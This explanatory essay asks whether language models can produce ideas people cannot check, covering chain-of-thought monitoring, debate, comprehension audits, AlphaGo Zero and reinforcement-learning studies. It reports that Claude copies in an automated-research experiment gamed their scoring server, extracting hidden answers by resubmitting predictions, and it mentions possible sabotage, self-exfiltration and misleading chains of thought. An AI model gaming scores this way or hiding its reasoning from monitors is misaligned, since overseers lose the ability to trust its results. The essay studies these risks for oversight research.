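# Can an AI model produce ideas that people cannot check, and does it need to accumulate knowledge to do so?

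## What the question asks, and what it means for an idea to be beyond checking

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs, computer code and research plans. People who use this work have to decide whether it is right and whether it is safe to act on. Researchers in AI safety therefore ask whether a model could produce ideas too advanced for people to check. They also ask whether training would be enough for this, or whether a model would have to store what it finds and build on it over time, as human science does.

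An experiment from April 2026 illustrates this decision in practice. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how a team there gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and had reached 0.23. After five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the nine copies had a method that scored 0.97.

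The team then had to decide how useful the method was. The researchers read it and tried it on kinds of task that the copies had not worked on, where it scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. They also tried one of the copies' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. The gain there was half a point, too small to tell from noise, according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment. So a near-perfect score on the original test did not lead to a clear gain in production. The team could find this out because the methods were short enough to read and easy enough to try. The worry is about ideas that are too long to read and too hard to try.

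### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may break into "un", "believe" and "able".

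A forward pass is one run of the model, from the text so far to the next token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes how the model produces one token, which is added to the text, and the whole text then becomes the input for the next pass. An answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred passes. Each pass does a huge number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. These calculations are the model's private reasoning, and none of them leaves readable text.

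A model can work through a problem that takes many steps in sequence by writing out the intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and reading them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, liken this text to working memory. They argue that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any long enough sequence of steps has to pass through the text at some point. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the length of the longest sequence that can avoid the text the opaque serial depth.) But Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought could look harmless while leaving out the reasoning that matters.

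A model's context window is all the text it can take into account at one time, including its own notes. When a session ends, that text is gone, and the model is the same as before because its weights did not change. According to Anthropic's documentation, every session of its programming tool, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context window. If a model works out a clever step in a proof on Monday, it will have to work it out again on Tuesday unless it or someone else saved the step to a file.

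### The limited system and what people add to it

The question is most pointed for a model with very limited resources. Its weights are fixed, and it reasons privately for only a short time before answering. It has no memory of earlier sessions and no tools, so it cannot run a program, look anything up or do an experiment. Its ideas must come from what it learned in training and the brief computation it does before answering.

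That may still be a lot. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from its ability to learn facts about the universe that people have not learned. If so, the limited system could get ahead of its checkers without long reasoning, by starting from facts they do not know. Whether training supplies such facts is disputed.

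Developers rarely leave a capable model in this state, and the simplest addition is a set of stored notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder of files. Claude checks the folder before starting a task, writes down what it learns as it works, and reads the files again in later sessions. The tool's standard instruction warns that the context window might be reset at any moment and that Claude may lose whatever it has not recorded. Notes also take up room in the context window, and the Claude Code documentation advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. People can read these notes too, which is important for safety because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a memory that nobody could read might hold the results of any amount of hidden reasoning.

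Tools and experiments give a model information from outside itself. For example, a model that can run its code can find out whether the code works. If the model also keeps notes, it can run an accumulation loop, in which it proposes an idea, tests it, stores what survives and builds on that. The nine copies of Claude ran such a loop, with a server that scored their ideas, a forum for their findings and a store for their code.

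Unlike either of these, further training changes the model's weights. In one form, reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the training process changes it so that it tends to repeat what scored well. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for learning that happens while a system is in use, but the term doesn't make clear whether the weights change. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude as learning from a user's corrections, for example, but only a file of notes changes. Claude's weights also stayed the same in the experiment, because the copies trained only the small models they were studying.

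### Ways of checking an idea

To check an idea is to establish, by any means, whether it is right or safe to act on. The most familiar way is to read it. Wen and colleagues could follow the methods that the copies came up with, even one or two that they describe as alien, and understanding and verifying the methods took them far less time than proposing them would have. But reading is not automatically reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats human review as another stage of verification whose own reliability has to be established, and notes that developers of such systems rarely measure that reliability.

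A mechanical checker can do most of the checking without human judgement. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, goes through every step of a proof written in its language and rejects any that does not follow. Some answers are also easy to check even when they are hard to find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* uses the standard example, a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. Finding a setting that makes the formula true may take impossibly long, but a computer can quickly confirm that a given setting works. Most plans are not in a form that a computer can check like this, and nobody knows, for example, how to state "this drug is safe" in Lean.

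People can also test an idea by trying it out, as Anthropic's team did with Claude Sonnet 4. The value of a trial depends on what it measures, which is often a proxy checker, a stand-in for the truth, such as a human rating or a test score, that can be wrong. The nine copies found several ways to raise their score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and stopped using the weak teacher. Copies also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. The team caught and disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues say that none of them had predicted the tricks. Some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also did well on test questions chosen to differ from the training ones, even though such questions are the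 usual way to catch these methods.

A newer proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The judge could never get through a program of ten thousand lines, but if the debaters narrow their disagreement to one line, the judge may be able to settle it by reading that line. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) accepts that a suitable procedure can let people check a claim whose computation they could not reproduce. It raises a concern about what else people conclude from the debate, since a debater who says only true things can still steer how the judge interprets the evidence by choosing which ones to mention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate among the methods worth studying but cautions that it might not scale to superhuman systems.

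All of these checks might fail for some ideas. Suppose a model recommends releasing an engineered microbe into the sea to absorb carbon, and predicts that it will do no harm for a century. The model's reasoning relies on concepts that no biologist can follow. The prediction can't be stated in a formal language, and the debaters never reach a point that a judge can settle. The only full test is to release the microbe. Anthropic calls research "alien science" when its ideas are very hard to verify, or are corrupt in ways that people struggle to catch. Wen and colleagues could understand the copies' ideas, but they expect hard-to-verify ideas to emerge eventually if developers reward models only for outcomes.

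### Checking and understanding

A person understands an idea when they grasp why it is right well enough to explain it and build on it. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) describes such an idea as one that, put into words, would make a person say "I get it now" and go on to further insights. Many ideas pass a check without being understood in this sense. Carter's *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on scientific results that people cannot follow, gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Chess players also rely on engines whose moves they often cannot explain.

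In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, though he thought serious rewriting could change that.

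Conversely, people can understand an idea and still be wrong to believe it. Wen and colleagues remark that many research ideas that sound principled turn out not to work.

Checking an idea matters more than understanding it when people decide whether to act on it. It is reasonable to take metformin because of its record. But understanding an idea gives people some warning of where it will stop working, which a record of past successes does not. Because Wen and colleagues knew how the copies' method worked, they could suggest why it failed on Claude Sonnet 4. The method relied on the strong model's own preferences between answers to correct the weak teacher's mistakes, and those preferences may have been too faint on the production data.

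### Beyond anyone, or beyond the time available

"No one can check it" may mean that no expert could, even with unlimited time, but far more often it means that no one will get round to it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it goes beyond expert understanding. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can supervise and approve a result without understanding it.

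They propose that independent auditors pick out pieces of work and have the people responsible explain them without help from AI. If those people cannot, development of that piece stops until they can. They consider approval without comprehension meaningless. That is too strong as a general rule, since someone has a very good reason to accept a theorem that Lean has checked. It is more convincing for the code and experiments they have in mind, where no mechanical checker covers everything that could go wrong. Even under their audit, nobody would have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because researchers do not understand them well enough.

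The two kinds of failure need different remedies. More reviewers or a slower pace would help with a backlog of readable code, but not with the microbe.

### Why the answer matters for safety

People may one day adopt plans from AI that could do catastrophic harm, either because the model made a mistake or because training gave it aims its developers did not intend. If people can vet what a capable model proposes, they have a chance to reject a harmful plan before acting on it. Otherwise they have to trust the model, and nobody has a dependable way to tell when that trust is deserved. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that a flaw in AI-written research can pass into the next model trained with it, where it is hard to fix and may be impossible to detect.

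Whether a model needs to accumulate knowledge matters because accumulation leaves traces. Notes are files that people can open, experiments produce logs, and a developer decides when to train a model further. If a model needs these things to produce ideas that people cannot check, developers can inspect and restrict them. Developers have fewer ways to detect or prevent such ideas if fixed weights and a moment of private reasoning are enough. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the most severe harms, such as a model sabotaging work or copying itself out of its developer's control, would take enough planning to show up in written reasoning. They leave open whether this is true of the most serious harms in general.

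People hold roughly four views on the underlying question. Some think that a model with no way to accumulate knowledge and build on it will produce only ideas that people can check, however much text it was trained on. Others think that training alone can take a model beyond the people it learned from. A third group thinks that new insight requires changing the model's weights, and that no amount of notes can substitute for this. A fourth thinks that written notes, tools and many copies working together are enough, even if the weights stay fixed.

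## The view that a model without a loop stays within human reach

Take a model with fixed weights, no notes and no tools. There is a reassuring argument that people will always be able to check what it proposes, because it has no way to get far from what they already know:

1. Everything the model knows comes from text that people wrote.
2. It can take only a few steps of thought privately before it has to write something down.
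3. Any longer train of thought must go into written text, and people can read that text.
4. Nothing it works out in one session carries over to the next.

On this view, people can check any idea that a model without a loop presents, because the idea is either a few steps from something they know or comes with the reasoning that led to it.

No one seems to defend the whole argument in this form, and its parts come from people who were asking other questions. Goedecke's *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* reports that AI sceptics often make the claim about human text. They reason that a model only estimates the next token from text it has seen, so at best it can reshuffle ideas that people have already had.

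The claims about private and written thought come from Korbak and colleagues, who hold that long reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought and that people can, by default, understand what a model writes there. They were arguing that developers can watch a model for signs of bad intentions, which is a separate question from how advanced its ideas can get.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern comes closest to making the whole argument. Gwern calls models with fixed weights amnesiacs and suggests that they are trapped in their prior knowledge, where everything is "either known or almost known". But Gwern wanted to explain why no model had yet had a breakthrough, and did not ask whether people could check one.

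The argument also assumes that people can check anything close to what they already know. Most of its problems come from this assumption.

### What human text contains

A model trained on text may know less than the people who wrote it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. One of its cases is a 2014 study in which scientists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. If researchers mostly settle such questions in conversation, the model gets the fringe paper without the reasons for ignoring it.

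But text can also contain facts that nobody has noticed. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski points to an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning, though no single line of the training text contained the answer. Demski thinks a model may build a picture of the world from scattered information in the same way, and that the picture may include things no one has written down. He grants that the setup was artificial, since people already knew the answer.

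Anyone can confirm the answer about Paris with a map. It would be much harder to confirm a side effect that a model had inferred from ten thousand case reports, none of which mentioned it. Although the idea would come entirely from human writing, a doctor could not check it just by thinking about it. Somebody would have to redo the analysis or run a trial.

Predicting human text can also be harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an online list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the rest of an entry from the product has to factor it, which is far harder for large numbers. Paul Christiano agreed in a comment that such a model could in the limit become much smarter than a person. He thought it an open question whether a model does its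 most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. If a model gets its best answers by copying the steps a person would take, people should be able to follow those steps.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for results that no person wrote down. Current models' knowledge therefore no longer comes entirely from human text.

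### A few steps, but from anywhere

The claim that models can reason only briefly without writing it down has better support. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) looked at models with public weights and found that the longest run of unwritten steps they can perform has grown slowly in recent years. They warn that new designs that pass a model's internal state forward instead of text could increase it greatly.

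Even so, a language model covers more fields than any person knows, so it can find something new without going far beyond what people already know. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), most mathematicians expected a known construction to be about the best possible, so they generally tried to prove the conjecture. The counterexample used algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics. An expert in that branch who set out to find it would probably have succeeded, but no such expert had a reason to try.

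The counterexample was close to what mathematicians collectively knew but far from what most of them knew individually. A great many possible results are like this. If science had a thousand specialities, there would be about half a million pairs of them and 166 million groups of three, and most of these combinations would have no expert. In January 2026, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, said that models excelled at finding connections across fields and surfacing forgotten solutions, as Slashdot reported, though he still thought then that they could not make novel discoveries.

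Experts can divide the work of checking. This works well for a proof, because a number theorist can check the number theory, a geometer can check the geometry, and they can pass each other exact statements. A practical plan may not divide so neatly. Suppose a model recommends a new lining for water pipes. A chemist confirms that the material is stable in water, a microbiologist confirms that bacteria cannot feed on an intact surface, and an engineer approves the flow. The lining may still be dangerous if fast water at the bends wears it into fragments that bacteria can feed on, which none of the experts checked for because it was outside their fields.

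A team that studied the lining together might well find the problem, so the objection from breadth does not show that the idea is out of human reach. But the team's members would need time and a reason to talk to one another, and the official who has to approve the lining next week may have neither.

### Working that people can read

When a model writes out a long train of thought, people may be able to read every line and still not be able to check the whole. A context window limits how much one session can produce, but a window of a million tokens would have room for about 100,000 short lines of proof. At a minute a line, a reader would need more than 200 eight-hour days to read them, and would also have to notice if a case ruled out on line 3,000 came back on line 80,000.

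Readers can also miss errors in much shorter texts. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that write proofs and review one another's work. The system found a flaw in a 2020 paper about publishing data without exposing the people in it. The counterexample needed only three items, and tests then showed that the paper's algorithm did not give the promised privacy. People had written the flawed proof for other people to read. The case also supports the reassuring argument, because anyone can check a three-item counterexample once they have it.

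A proof assistant can check the lines instead, but as Kulkarni says, people often find formal proofs hard to read. A proof assistant also wouldn't help the official with the pipe lining.

Whether the text stays readable depends on how developers train the model. Its design forces it to write its reasoning down, but it learned to write legibly from human text and could lose that habit. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained only on results drifted away from legible English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest counting a piece of reasoning as readable if someone can answer questions about how the model reasoned just by looking at it. Sheffield and colleagues, in their measure of unwritten thought, instead count a chain of thought as readable if it began as an imitation of human text, even if later training makes it illegible in practice. This lets developers calculate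 the measure before training starts, but a model could score well on it and still write things that nobody can follow.

A readable text can also leave out why the model thought of the idea. This hardly matters in mathematics. For example, Claude helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and the counterexample was quick to check. It is less clear how the model found it, and Schneier on Security can only suggest some mixture of learned intuition and extensive search.

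A person can confirm every reason a model gives for a recommendation without checking what produced it. Suppose a model picks one compound out of five hundred for a drug trial and lists six properties in its favour. A chemist confirms all six. If forty of the other compounds have the same six properties, then something else decided the choice, and the chemist has not checked it. It could have been a real pattern in the literature that the model never stated, an accident of training, or an aim that the developers did not intend.

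### Starting again every session

A model with no notes and fixed weights by definition carries nothing over between sessions, but it is unclear how much this holds the model back. Gwern's evidence is that no one with anterograde amnesia, which prevents people from forming new memories, seems ever to have produced a major novelty. This is weak evidence, because the condition is rare and comes from brain damage, and probably few of the people who had it were working at the front of a science. Someone with amnesia also might still see something new in an afternoon, even though they can't build on last month's work. A model that has read most of what people have published might see many new things in that time.

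Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, expects AI discoveries to become part of the training data for later models. Each new model would then start a little further on, even if no model kept a memory of its own work. This is also an accumulation loop, but it is slow and runs through publications, so people have a chance to read each result before the next model is trained on it. They may not read them all, though. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found 377 new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server for mathematics in January 2026 and 743 in July.

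### The dispute over novel insight

In 2025 people mostly argued about the simpler question of whether language models had produced any new ideas at all. That April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact had not, as far as he knew, made a single discovery. Cole Wyeth wrote on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a main topic, that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science.

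Demski replied with a story he had heard second-hand. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help on the internet. He asked a language model, which gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the setup that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had learned it online, but he searched again using the details and could not find it anywhere. Demski asked whether anyone could confirm the rumour or supply a better example.

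The examples readers offered were all open to objection. An immunologist reported that an OpenAI model gave him a novel idea for cancer treatment, but another reader warned that he was known to be overenthusiastic about AI, and nobody could say whether the idea worked. A Google system proposed five explanations for a puzzle in biology, including one that a research team had confirmed but not yet published. But a reader found that the team had apparently published a related result and given it to the system. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, solved a recognised problem in combinatorics, but it used an evolutionary search that generated millions of programs, a few of which worked.

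One reader complained that people could argue against any example. Wyeth answered that the line was not sharp, but that a proof of any open conjecture would count unless someone had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. That June, RAND published a commentary, predicting in its title that people would argue for years about whether language models could make new discoveries.

Models met Wyeth's standard in about a year. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude had just solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison 2026). By August METR could name three problems that AI had helped to solve that year, all from well-known lists that mathematicians had compiled long before. Goedecke had found no notable new ideas from language models in his earlier essay, but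 he now wrote that they had gone from few to many.

Forecasters had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster revisits her January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided the prediction was clearly wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

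Two sceptics writing in Schneier on Security no longer doubted that AI had produced new mathematical ideas, but they questioned how deep those ideas were. They divided the year's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and found none that had required an extensive new theory. They were confident that AI would one day manage that too, and guessed that it would be sooner rather than later.

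### New ideas and uncheckable ideas

None of this refutes the view that a model without a loop stays within human reach. Wyeth claimed that models had produced nothing new, but this view holds only that they produce nothing people cannot check, so new ideas alone don't contradict it. The chemist's story, if true, counts against Wyeth's claim and fits this view very well. The idea was new as far as the chemist could tell, but it was one step beyond what chemists knew, and he checked it by trying it.

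The 2026 results do not confirm the view either. METR notes that when a single number can measure progress on a problem, checking a solution generally takes few resources. Lists of discoveries also include only ideas that somebody has checked, so they could not include one that nobody can check.

Many of the systems also had more to work with than the model the view describes. FunSearch built on its best programs, and Kulkarni's agents revised their proofs after each round of review. If these systems mostly produced quick-to-check counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, a model with fewer resources will probably not produce anything much stranger. This somewhat supports the view, but it is weak evidence about later models that start with more knowledge.

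Evidence against the view would have to be an idea from such a model that competent people tried and failed to check. It would more likely turn up in biology or medicine than in mathematics, and it would be hard to recognise. One reader of the LessWrong thread could not tell whether models' ideas in biology and chemistry were significant, or whether models proposed hundreds of them and most failed. Similarly, a specialist thought the immunologist's idea was remarkable, but nobody in the thread could say whether it was right. Somebody still had to run the experiment to find out, and there was no sign that the idea was too advanced for them.

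## The view that training alone can carry a model past its teachers

Reinforcement learning can put things in a model's weights that nobody wrote, whereas the reassuring argument depends on the weights storing only what people have written. Each round of attempts builds on the last because it starts from the weights that the last round changed. Training is therefore itself a way to accumulate knowledge, and it happens before anyone uses the model.

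If so, it matters less that the weights stay fixed afterwards. In one forward pass, a model with no notes, tools or chain of thought could still give a judgement that took millions of trials to form. The best evidence for this comes from board games.

### How a program taught itself Go

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone. Earlier versions had started by studying human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

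The program has two parts. A neural network takes in the board and, in one pass, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then looks ahead by trying out moves and replies, using the network to choose which lines to follow and to judge the positions they reach. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the two parts improve each other through self-play:

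1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are random play.
2. In each position, the search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It spends more of them on moves that turn out well, so each move's share of the simulations is usually a better guide than the network's first guess.
3. The program chooses its move according to these shares. It plays both sides to the end, and the rules decide the winner.
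4. Training changes the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's shares, and its estimate of the winner moves towards the real result.
5. The improved network makes the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and uses 40% of its simulations on it. After training, the network will rate that move more highly in that position and in similar ones, without having to search. Training reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the predicted result, z is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), p is the network's move probabilities and π is the share of simulations the search gives each move. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities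 get closer to the search's shares.

The larger of two versions played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. The program rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn almost at the start. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of starting to learn, so imitating experts well was not the best way to play.

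DeepMind soon applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced the resulting program, AlphaZero.

### How much of the skill is in a single pass

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching during the game. To find out how much, Silver and colleagues had the network play without search, always choosing the move it gave the highest probability. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

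| Player | Elo rating | Earlier record against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | none |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat the European champion, Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | none |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which did search. A single pass through the network was therefore probably enough for professional-level play, although these ratings come from games between programs. But the network was rated more than 2,000 points below the full system, which, taken literally, means it would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against it. AlphaGo Zero was superhuman because it combined trained judgement with lookahead.

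Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a model could play chess without lookahead. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, score every legal move in every position. The resulting 15 billion or so scores would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years to compute. They then trained a Transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To play, the model scores each legal move and picks the best, without working through the opponent's replies. This takes one pass per legal move, or about 30 passes for a typical position.

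The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It had not simply memorised the answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps partly because people resign lost games, while programs play on and give the model more chances to make mistakes. The model kept no plan from one move to the next, and in completely winning positions it sometimes made moves that brought it no closer to winning. The researchers let Stockfish help choose the move in those positions, so the system did use some search.

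This model did not surpass its teacher. Stockfish, given the same time per move as when it produced the training data, had a rating of 2713 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues say that their method is unlikely to do much better than the engine that supplies the scores. Self-play has no teacher to set such a limit. Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's approach, also has networks that play well without search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the best of these was rated 2418, compared with 2299 for their own model and 2858 for Leela with search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network, using a single pass for each move, won all five games against a player rated above 2100. That is the level of a strong amateur, so the match shows little about whether the network plays at grandmaster strength.

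So a model can show far more skill in a single pass than most people ever acquire, and it can learn that skill through self-play, without human examples. In both games, though, the strongest play still needed some search.

### Why a strong player may be unable to check the move

The network outputs numbers without reasons. A strong player who doubts a move can check some of the likely replies, but the move may be good because of what happens forty moves later. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper on Leela's networks, describes a position where the model finds the only move that saves a draw, which sets up a fortress, a position that the stronger side can never break down. Calculating further ahead is a poor way to confirm a fortress, because there is always another attempt to consider.

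A player can also test a move by playing on, but one game proves little, since a later mistake may decide it. If the network gives one move a 58% chance of winning and another 55%, a player would need about 2,000 games with each move to tell reliably that the first was better. That is far too many to play before the original game ends.

Chess players can consult a stronger engine, and researchers have had some success teaching grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero. Chess is still a useful case because it shows the difference between checking a game's result and checking a move. Anyone can tell who won a game, so the training process had a perfectly reliable measure of success, but someone who has to choose a move before the game ends may have no way to check it.

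### The dispute over language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. They start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The model makes several attempts at a problem, often eight, and a checker marks each right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely.

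This resembles self-play but lacks two things that helped AlphaGo Zero. There is usually no search to produce anything better than the model's own attempts, so training can only choose among them. Success is also not guaranteed. Every game of Go has a winner, so even a random player has successes to learn from, but a model may fail every attempt at a hard problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model then learns nothing from that problem. The standard method compares each attempt's score with the group's average, and if all eight attempts score 0, none is better than average.

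Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

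Suppose a test has only two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2%, so its average score on a single attempt is 6%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Now suppose that training raises the chance on the first problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on the second. The average score on a single attempt rises to 45%, while the score with 256 attempts falls to 50%. The trained model is much more useful, even though it can solve only one of the two problems.

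Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On competition problems kept out of training, reinforcement learning raised one model's single-attempt score from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered its score with 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. They checked a sample of the base model's rare successes for lucky guesses and found that most contained valid reasoning. The base model was also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained model produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit. Training on a stronger model's solutions did take a model past that limit, but the new ability then came from a teacher.

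Newer models show the same pattern. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on tasks that require using tools over several steps. The researchers expected these skills to come from later training, because they are less common in ordinary text. On a simulated shopping test, the largest Gemma 4 base model failed all 128 attempts on 12% of the tasks, and the finished model did so on 44%. However, the share of tasks that the model always solved rose from none to 26%. The developers do not publish their full training methods, so the additional failures may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

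*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes a small result of this kind. A base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, while the trained version solved 19. The result influenced the team's decision to cancel a planned longer training run. The report cautions that 30 problems are few and that a very different method might still expand what a model can do.

### Evidence that training adds something new

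Critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion point out that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the choice of training problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it in 256, so further practice can't add to the total and may crowd out other solutions. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

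*ProRL* reports that long training on varied tasks let a model solve puzzles it could not solve before. *BroRL* (2025) reports that a model trained this way stopped improving after 3,000 steps, but improved again when it made 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides might be right, because training first strengthens answers that are already common, which makes rare ones rarer, and may only later start to strengthen a rare but better answer. But more training is not enough by itself. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, increasing the passes through the same problems from 5 to 20 barely changed the single-attempt score and lowered the score with 256 attempts from 75% to 71%.

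The clearest gains come from artificial tasks, where researchers can control what the model has seen. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model had seen. On one family of puzzles, their model wrote no fully correct programs in 128 attempts at each puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct programs, did not improve it. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After this warm-up, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time, but that was enough for it to learn from. When they went back to rewarding only fully correct programs, performance changed little for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

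In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed a model accumulating methods. They trained a small model to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". On the harder problems, the model did not have room to write out all the steps. The original model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had invented shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a". By the end of training, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier and kept in its weights.

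Both experiments support the view that training can teach a model to do things it could not do before, but neither produced anything that people could not understand. The researchers knew the rules and could classify every shortcut as valid or invalid.

### Where the dispute stands

By late 2026 researchers had begun to ask when training adds new abilities, rather than whether it ever does. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that this depends on what the base model can do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has all the necessary skills but cannot combine them, training may teach it to do so. If it lacks one of the skills, it probably needs other training first.

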